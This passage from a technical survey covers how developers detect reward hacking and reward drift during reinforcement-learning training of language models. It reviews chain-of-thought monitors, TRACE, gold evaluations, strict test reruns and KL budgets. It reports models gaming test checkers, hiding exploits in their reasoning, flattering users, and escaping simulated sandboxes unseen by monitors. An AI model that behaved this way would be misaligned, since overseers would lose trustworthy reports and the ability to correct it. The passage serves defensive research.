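At step 40, a monitor would therefore have found little by looking for admitted cheating, but it might have done much better by looking for the trick itself, which the reasoning at that step already describes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking a monitor why a model gave its answer and asking which steps the model took to reach it. Asking about the steps seems better for an early alarm.

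Beigi and colleagues' direct questions to saved checkpoints also show when each ability appeared. By their threshold, the policy could judge a program's correctness from about step 27, predict the tests' verdict from about step 47, and explain how a wrong program passes the tests from about step 103.

The two earlier signals would make poor alarms, because a policy that is learning to program should get better at judging programs, and competent programming includes thinking about what the tests check. The ability to explain an exploit is a more specific signal, and it still appeared about 60 steps before sustained exploitation.

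Direct questions showed that the policy recognized exploits, but about a third of that recognition was missing from its ordinary reasoning. A monitor that read only this reasoning would still have had most of the evidence.

The direct questions also provided information that the current exploit rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were exploits, the exploit rate after 20 more steps was about 5% for those with low scores on all three abilities together and 37% for those with high scores. The 37% rate was also higher than the 25% for checkpoints that had low scores but already exploited in 15% to 30% of responses.

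A policy can have a high score without currently exploiting the tests, because the score reflects what the policy is able to do. When the researchers switched a late checkpoint to the complete tests, exploits fell from 40% of responses to 3%, but the score barely moved from 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and exploitation reached its onset threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If a developer repairs a checker halfway through a run, the policy may therefore still be quicker to exploit a flaw than a fresh one, even if its behaviour looks clean.

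The researchers found similar signals in the policy's activations, starting a few steps earlier still. But they derived the activation directions for these signals from step 200 of training, after exploitation had taken hold. A developer watching a new run would need directions from an earlier run, and those might not carry over.

### Exploits that take almost no reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitors can miss exploits that are so simple they need no planning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems. In some runs, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number, and the models learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A 72-billion-parameter monitor did badly on these responses because everything before the last line was ordinary mathematics.

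They then made the leaked answer harder to use. Instead of 12, for example, the prompt might contain 3×3+3, and other versions needed more steps. The policy had to do this arithmetic in its reasoning, and the monitor caught the exploit, which it had missed when the prompt gave the answer directly.

Harder exploits also spread more slowly. With the direct answer, the policy reached almost full reward within a few training steps, and every extra piece of arithmetic slowed it down. The slow exploits therefore left the most reasoning for a monitor to read, while the fastest left almost none, even though they need the quickest alarm.

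Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a test that does not depend on what the reasoning contains. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the policy answer immediately, and records the average proxy reward at each point. A policy that is using a shortcut can often earn the reward long before its reasoning is complete. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept.

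Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. An honest response might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.28. A response that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.95. TRACE flags responses whose area is above the average for the policy before training.

In one comparison, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, then mixed its exploits with its honest responses to problems that had no leak. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while the chain-of-thought monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, where the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The model had learned to justify the copied program after the fact in a way that read like normal reasoning.

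TRACE could also help a developer identify the exploit. The researchers sorted responses into two clusters by score and gave both to a language model, which identified the problem number as the leak. The model failed to identify the leak when they sorted the responses by the chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts instead.

TRACE detects exploitation soon after it starts but does not forecast it. Its score rose sharply once the policy started to exploit the leak and stayed flat in runs without a leak. The test needs several extra answers at each point where it cuts off the reasoning, which adds up to a lot of compute if a developer checks all 256 rollouts at every step. A policy that pads its reasoning after finding an honest answer will also get a higher score. The test cannot be applied when a policy writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model in one of the coding set-ups.

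TRACE also assumes that a model needs written reasoning to solve a task honestly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that their models relied less on that reasoning for multiple-choice questions and certain logic puzzles, where a policy can guess from the options. On such tasks, earning the reward early in the reasoning is weak evidence of an exploit.

### Legibility in late 2026

That assumption has become much weaker since TRACE appeared. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute (AISI), December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

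A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

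A competent programmer needs much less than 40 minutes to think of an object that compares as equal to anything. A policy as capable as Astra may therefore be able to devise most of the exploits described so far without writing down a plan. It may still write one, since a model can write down steps that it doesn't need to, but monitoring can no longer depend on the policy having to do so.

In its own evaluations, OpenAI also found a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

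Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to do this even when told that a monitor was reading. By December, according to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out a topic on request but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often a policy would do this unasked.

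*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, finds that better text prediction after pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers say both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. If the link holds, legibility will keep falling as a side effect of ordinary progress.

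A faulty reward may itself make a model's reasoning unreadable, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies it as a separate cause. This is a problem because developers most need the monitor when the reward is faulty. Training against a monitor can also make it uninformative. For example, in a small Google run that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

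Monitors that see only a model's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the tests, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These tests used finished models, not training runs, but they suggest that monitoring actions will not automatically make up for less readable reasoning.

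### Why drift may leave nothing to read

Gradual drift is harder to catch. A chain-of-thought monitor would miss it even if the chain of thought recorded all of the policy's reasoning, because the policy doesn't need a plan to write slightly longer or more confident answers. In the earlier example, the over-rewarded stock phrase spreads without the policy having to identify the judge's error.

In gradual reward drift, the reasoning behind a response may be sincere. Before a longer answer about anaemia, a policy might write that the patient would probably also want to know about diet. It might write the same before a good answer, so the monitor has no sign of intentional exploitation to detect. The extra sentence about diet is a fault only when the judge scores it higher than the patient would.

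Drift in judge-graded training may sometimes show in the chain of thought, if the policy begins to write about what a grader would like to see. A developer could count such remarks from step to step, and an increase would suggest that the policy has begun to reason about the judge. But a policy that is simply answering carefully might also mention covering all the criteria, and the evidence that reasoning about the grader comes before exploitation is from coding runs. Monitors can miss even a single large bias. In CHERRL, where the quirk was worth half a point, chain-of-thought monitors missed three of the six judge-graded runs.

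A developer could instead use the monitor to assess whether the response deserves its score. In the haemoglobin example, the monitor would have to detect that the explanation of plasma volume is missing. The reasoning helps little with this because the fault is in the response, so the monitor effectively becomes a second judge. Its value then depends on how much more accurate it is than the judge that supplies the reward.

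## Held-out gold evaluations and the gap between proxy and gold reward

A more accurate judge is useful even if it never reads the policy's reasoning. At intervals during a run, a developer can have the policy answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, which it does not train on, and compute both the proxy reward and the more accurate judge's score, the gold reward, for each response. Plotting both averages against the training step shows whether gold reward rises along with proxy reward.

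Held-out gold evaluations don't require a list of exploits or readable reasoning, so they can detect gradual drift as well as sudden exploits. But their cost limits how often a developer can run them, and noise can hide small declines.

### A wide gap and a falling gold reward

Let Q be the true average quality of the responses at some step. The average proxy reward P and the average gold reward G are then

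P = Q + a

G = Q + b

where a and b are the average errors of the two judges. The proxy-gold gap is a − b.

Suppose the training judge scores every response 20 points too high and the gold judge makes no errors. The gap between proxy and gold reward is 20 points at every check, including the one before training starts, so it is no evidence that the policy has learned to exploit anything. As long as each judge's error stays constant, both rewards rise and fall with response quality. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, at least one judge's error must have changed.

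Yang and colleagues rely on this argument in their medical and science runs. They interpret only how the two curves move apart, never the size of the gap.

Even a growing gap can be harmless. Suppose the gold judge gives two thirds of the credit that the training judge gives. If the proxy reward rises from 30 to 60 points because the responses really improve, the gold reward rises from 20 to 40, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. A gold reward that falls while the proxy reward rises is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a gap that widens while both rise.

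The gold reward can still misrepresent quality, because the gold judge's own error can change as the policy changes. If the gold judge penalizes headings and the policy starts to use more of them, b falls, and the gold reward can fall with no loss of quality. It is more dangerous when a new trick exploits both judges, because a and b then rise together and the gold reward keeps climbing while quality falls. Neither curve can rule this out, so a developer also has to read the responses.

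### Gold reward in six rubric-graded runs

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They evaluated the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from the hard subset of HealthBench and the science policies on 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold and proxy rewards both rose at first. The gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. In the science run, the gold reward peaked near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. The reward on the training prompts did not reveal these declines, averaging 98.0% over the last 200 steps of the medical run and 94.8% in the science run.

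| Run | Peak gold reward | Average gold reward, steps 400–600 | Fall (points) | Average gap, steps 400–600 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 3.0 | 40.3 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 4.7 | 46.9 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 3.5 | 50.0 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 17.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 15.9 | 48.1 |

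The size of the gap is a poor predictor of how many points a model loses. Of the six runs, the smallest medical model had the widest gap but one of the smallest drops, while the largest science model had the narrowest gap and lost 17 points.

The responses suggest that quality really did decline, and that the gold judge didn't simply dislike the later style. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science response reached the length limit. The training judge's errors were also almost all false acceptances. At step 600 of the larger medical run, it accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% when the gold judge accepted them.

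The study was designed mainly to test a remedy that removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half of the criteria removed, the fall in science scores shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Peak scores hardly differed with and without the remedy, so comparing only the best checkpoints would have missed most of the benefit. Almost every configuration was run only once, so it is unclear how much the timing and depth of the falls vary by chance.

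### Counting undeserved new credit

An average can hide what the policy is currently learning, because most of the score comes from things it could already do. Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at recent changes. At each check, they found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three judges on their panel reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

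exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the response to the pregnant patient earned nothing at one check and full marks at the next, but still does not explain plasma volume. The plasma volume criterion has a weight of 5 out of 10, so the exploitation rate for this response is 50%. The rule is cautious, since a credit does not count as exploitation if only two of the three panel judges reject it.

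The researchers measured the rate on 300 held-out prompts in each subject, using a policy with 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

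The starting values depend mostly on the judge. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with about 5% for the stronger judge. A science run that starts at 63% may therefore be no more exploited than a medical run that starts at 39%. The change from the starting value is more informative than the value itself, as is also true of the gap.

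But the exploitation rate can also rise without any increase in errors, because it is the undeserved share of new credits. If undeserved new credits stay at 39 per check while deserved ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. The earlier model of drift predicts a shift like this late in a run. Random changes in the judge's verdicts add to the effect, since each reversal in the policy's favour counts as new credit. A rising exploitation rate is therefore a sign that further training will bring little improvement, even when it does not show that the policy is getting worse.

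Other measures from these runs support the stronger reading. Under the weak judge, the panel's reward levelled off, and between steps 200 and 450 the medical policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench. Under the strong judge, HealthBench scores stayed near their peak until the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the undeserved credits by type. In 36.0% of cases the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, in 34.6% it credited something the response had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a match that was too loose, such as the right topic without the right claim. These shares barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Undeserved credit of every type increased, so a monitor for new types of error would not have detected the change.

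### A signal that needs no judge

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy answers each of 300 held-out prompts ten times with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes the average log-probability per token of each response twice, with the rubric still in the instructions and with the prompt alone:

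Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, Δ is −0.3 nats per token. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ rises towards zero. If training instead teaches the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses, its responses without the rubric stop getting closer to those with it, and Δ levels off or falls.

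This works only if the guided responses stay good. They were a stable target in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, at least 0.45 higher than it scored the policy's ordinary responses at any point.

In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, Δ and the panel's reward peaked at the same check for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward for the largest policy. In those three runs, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

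The researchers also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between Δ and the panel's reward. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will be strongly correlated. The positions of the peaks are better evidence, but a developer can recognise a peak only after several later checks are lower, and an error of 100 steps is far too large for a takeover that lasts 20 steps.

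### When the rubric is the problem

The signals so far compare two readings of the same rubric, so they cannot reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Δ cannot reveal such a fault either, because the policy's guided responses follow the same rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical run with the strong judge, a run that looked healthy by every measure above. They had the panel of three models compare responses from the trained policy with responses from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

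On a scale from 1 to 7, rubric-free scores for completeness rose by 1.07 during training, while scores fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Responses became 2.8 times as long. The rubrics help explain these changes, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. People writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong.

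The instructions to the rubric-free judges may have exaggerated the difference. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises exactly what training had encouraged. Still, the outcome shows that the choice of gold measure can reverse the conclusion about a run. HealthBench did not reveal the decline either, and 76.1% of its rubric weight also rewards things that a response contains.

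Overall quality fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a developer who trains with rubrics should still have at least one gold measure that does not use them, such as a plain comparison with the starting model's responses.

### Stricter tests as the gold reward

In coding training, the gold reward can be a second run of the same program under stricter conditions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on difficult programming problems. The training evaluator was leaky because the test software ran in the same place as the policy's files, which could interfere with it. The strict evaluator, used only for checking, ran the program in a separate process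 and compared its outputs with the expected ones as text.

In one group of runs, the models had already trained on documents about the testing software, and the prompt did not mention exploits. For all four models, the pass rate under the leaky evaluator rose above the pass rate under the strict one, and known exploits accounted for most of the difference. In another group, the prompt described the exploits, and the pass rate rose under the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero under the strict one.

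Comparing the two results does not depend on the policy's reasoning. Two of the models in the first group concealed or excused nearly all of their exploits in their written reasoning.

A single disagreement between the evaluators is not conclusive, because the strict evaluator can fail a program for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a program as an exploit only if it also contained one of three known tricks. They read 400 of the programs that met this definition and confirmed that all of them were exploits. This suggests that the definition rarely flags a legitimate program, but it does not show how many exploits the definition misses. It missed at least the programs from two models that had learned to write the expected answers directly into their code. The strict evaluator accepted these programs because it used the same test inputs. A gold test run should therefore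 use new inputs as well as better isolation.

In the running example, an exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts produces two or three disagreements in a step of 256, assuming it never solves the problem. About 51 honest programs also pass in each step. If only 1 in 1,000 of them fails the strict run, honest programs alone would produce two disagreements in the same step about once in 830 steps. Each disagreement is then close to decisive evidence of an exploit, and an alarm triggered by two disagreements in a step goes off about 23 steps before the exploit reaches half of rollouts. Searching for a known exploit gives the same warning, but this method doesn't require the developer to know the exploit in advance.

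Honest programs often disagree far more than that, as Zhang's leaky test suites showed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed the differences and judged only about a third to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of all the patches. The rest were mostly harmless, such as a different order of results. In *hacktrace* (2026), roughly two in five passing programs that a judge considered honest failed hidden test cases.

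If 15% of honest passes in the running example fail the strict run, a normal step contains about eight disagreements, and the alarm threshold has to be about 18 disagreements to keep false alarms to one in 1,000 steps. The alarm then goes off when 4% of rollouts use the exploit, 16 steps before half of them do. This is still a few steps earlier than a pass-rate alarm, but a single disagreement is no longer decisive, so the developer has to look for an increase in the number of disagreements.

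Better gold tests would restore some of the lost warning, but the tests themselves need checking. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of them failed on the correct reference fix. Running each new test on a reference solution first, and discarding those that fail, removes these errors.

### Choosing which programs to check

If the strict run is too slow to use on every passing program, the developer can choose which ones to check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two sets of programming tasks in which about a quarter of rollouts were already exploits. Their method first checks the prompts with the fewest passing rollouts, because GRPO gives exploits on those prompts the largest advantages.

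In the first five steps of their LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the programs they checked this way were exploits, compared with 44% to 46% when they chose prompts at random. The difference is useful but modest, and both policies already exploited the tests often. The advantage might be larger when an exploit is still rare, because almost every pass on a very hard prompt would then be suspicious.

Li and colleagues used the strict evaluator's results to penalise exploits during training, which suppressed them within about ten steps. Once those results affect the reward, the evaluator is part of the proxy, and the researchers warn that the policy would then learn any blind spots in the evaluator. A developer who does this needs a separate measure as gold.

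### Checks that come too far apart

Held-out evaluations usually run every 20 to 25 steps, which is frequent enough to catch gradual drift but not an abrupt takeover. In a pilot experiment in *CoHARL* (2026), the share of attempts in which an 8-billion-parameter agent made up a completed result rose from 31% to 78% within 10 steps. Its log-odds rose by at least 0.2 per step, as in the running example.

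Hu and colleagues evaluated their policies on 163 held-out problems every 25 steps. At the growth rate of the running example, an exploit could appear in 0.5% of responses at one check, less than one program in 163, and in 43% at the next. If two disagreements trigger an alarm, the exploit becomes detectable about 22 steps before it reaches half of responses. The warning would come between 22 steps before that point and 3 steps after it, depending on when the next check falls.

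The sampling method for held-out answers can delay the warning further. Hu and colleagues took one answer per problem at temperature zero, so the policy always chose its most likely next word. This makes evaluations repeatable, but an exploit that the policy uses 10% of the time may not appear until it becomes the most likely choice. Sampling answers as in training avoids the problem.

For coding, the simplest solution is to run the strict tests on the training rollouts. The policy has already written these programs, and only those that pass the training tests need a second run, which is about 51 per step at the start of the running example. Over 20 steps, that is about as many strict runs as one evaluation on 1,000 prompts, but the developer gets a result at every step.

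The same approach costs more with a judge. At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, scoring 13 of 256 rollouts with the gold judge would double the judging cost of a step. A sample of 13 is too small to measure a slow decline, but it could reveal an exploit that has spread to a large share of responses.

### How small a fall a developer can detect

Drift leaves more time, but each step changes the gold reward very little, so the difficulty is telling a real decline from noise. Suppose the gold score varies across responses with a standard deviation of 33 points. The standard error of an average over 1,000 prompts is then 33/√1,000, or 1.04 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two such averages, which here amounts to

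SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, prompt by prompt. If the two checks use different prompts, r is zero and the standard error is about 1.5 points. A fall of three points, the size that the larger medical policy suffered, is then only two standard errors, which is weak evidence when a developer makes dozens of comparisons during a run.

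Using the same prompts at every check makes r positive, because a prompt that is hard at step 240 is usually still hard at step 400. The developer can then compare each prompt's results across checks. If r is 0.5, the standard error shrinks to 1.04 points, so the same fall is 2.9 standard errors.

| Prompts per check | Three-point fall, different prompts | Three-point fall, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
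| 300 | 1.1 standard errors | 1.6 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 2.0 standard errors | 2.9 standard errors |
| 3,000 | 3.5 standard errors | 5.0 standard errors |

Both the spread and the correlation are assumptions. A score between 0 and 100 that averages 30 could have a standard deviation as high as 46 points, which would make the same fall harder to detect. The correlation of 0.5 matches a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's average. Scores from two nearby checkpoints of one policy may well be more strongly correlated.

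Much of the remaining noise comes from the policy, which answers the same prompt differently each time. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces this noise, as does averaging neighbouring checkpoints. In Miller's example, with pass/fail scores and prompts of evenly spread difficulty, sampling four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance of a model's average score. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming problems. The paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints. If checks are 20 steps apart, five checkpoints span 80 steps, which is acceptable for detecting drift but much too long for catching an exploit that takes over suddenly.

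*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also summarizes a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a fall of two reported standard errors may be only about one true standard error.

Measuring the fall from the highest point also tends to exaggerate it. If the true gold reward stayed flat for a dozen checks, the highest measurement would still be about 1.2 points above the average by chance, under the same assumptions and with the same prompts. This may explain some of the three-point medical fall. However, the lower figure in that comparison is an average of 11 checks, so a single unlucky measurement cannot explain it, and the falls in science are far too large to be noise.

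An alarm based on a falling gold reward can only go off after the reward has peaked, so its lead time is negative if the peak is the reference onset. The delay may still do little harm when quality declines slowly, because a developer who saves checkpoints can go back to the one near the peak and lose only the compute spent since then.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A gold evaluation helps only if it measures what goes wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

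OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its pre-release checks. The evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the old one. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test had liked it.

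The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, and the A/B test also counted ratings and preferences, so the test that should have caught the problem shared a bias with the training reward. Similarly, gold reward keeps rising when a new exploit earns undeserved high scores from both the proxy and gold reward models.

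OpenAI does not describe how sycophancy developed during training, so we cannot tell from this case how early a suitable evaluation would have detected it. The company has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions suggest problems with the model's behaviour, even when the A/B test looks good.

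## Limits on distance from the starting model: KL budgets

A developer can measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model at every training step without a gold judge, because the measurement needs only the probabilities that the current and starting models give to each rollout. A KL budget limits this distance, on the theory that a proxy reward is most accurate for responses like the starting model's. This works fairly well against gradual drift, but an exploit that is rare in the starting model can spread to nearly every response while using only half of an ordinary budget.

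### Stopping rules, penalties and training logs

The simplest KL budget is a stopping rule, such as ending the run when the KL divergence passes 20 nats. More often, developers use a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where the weight β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. Many set-ups adjust β during the run to hold the KL near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical study of these penalties. The penalty then acts as a soft budget.

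Some training logs show the total KL of the whole response, and others show the average per token. A 500-token response that averages 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 5 nats, so a KL budget is ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two it limits.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, uses the whole-response average and calls 3 to 10 nats healthy. It treats a slow increase as normal and a sudden spike as a problem.

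A KL estimate from samples is noisy because the log-ratio of current to starting probability varies a lot between responses. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, their variance is twice their mean. At a KL of 4.5 nats, the standard deviation is therefore 3 nats, and an average over 256 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.19 nats.

### The 2022 scaling law

The best-known evidence for a budget comes from the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward, measured relative to the starting policy, closely followed

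gold = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinite slope.

To find the peak, take the derivative with respect to d, which is a − b ln d − b, and set it to zero. This gives

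d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward at that point is b × d. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL of about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 | 1.11 | 62% |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping at half or twice the ideal distance loses less than 10% of the gain. But the position of the peak depends heavily on b. The peak would be at 7 nats if b were 0.5, and at 41 nats if b were 0.35. A developer therefore needs some information about the judge to choose a budget.

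One way to set a KL budget is to run gold evaluations throughout one full run and limit later runs to the KL at which gold reward peaked. Two of Gao and colleagues' results support this. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. As the proxy got larger, b fell smoothly while a stayed about the same. The budget would have to be measured again if the judge or training method changed.

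Under the same law, retraining the proxy on fresh preferences could also extend the budget. If the developer does this k times during training, and each retrained proxy is as good as the first was at the start, the predicted gold reward rises by b × d × ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula and did not test it.

### Penalties as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping the run earlier. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL, so it didn't steer the policy towards improvements that need less movement. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the proxy-gold gap. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

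*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the test with a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge fine-tuned from a 14-billion-parameter model. It used penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores. The policies exploited the training judge in a similar way at every weight. The experiment used only one judge and one policy, but its result agrees with the older one, which came from very different models.

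### How much distance the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data made the proxy safer to optimise, but they found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Suppose M comparisons between pairs of responses are available, a share s of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt, and true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then a policy within K nats of the starting model can improve on it by at most

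σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2sM)])

The second term in the brackets limits how much the policy can learn from the data. With 100,000 comparisons, the data contains at most 200,000 responses. If a tenth of them are relevant to a prompt, the policy can at most learn to pick the best of about 20,000, which puts it ln(20,000), or 9.9 nats, from the starting model. Beyond that distance, the data contains no more information about which responses are good, so further movement can only follow the proxy's errors.

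Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of sM. In the example, ten times as many labelled comparisons would raise the budget only from 9.9 to 12.2 nats.

The tests of the formula used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, the peak gold reward grew with the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992. A fit to ln M itself was almost as good, with an R² of 0.990, so the data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root specifically.

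These experiments selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL for the same increase in reward, so the recommended number of nats may not carry over. The formula also has no obvious use when the reward comes from a test suite or a general-purpose judge with a rubric, because the developer has no M to put into it.

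### Training directly on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model. They adjust the policy to favour the preferred response in each pair, with a parameter that controls how far the policy can move from the starting model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three of these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven settings of that parameter, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

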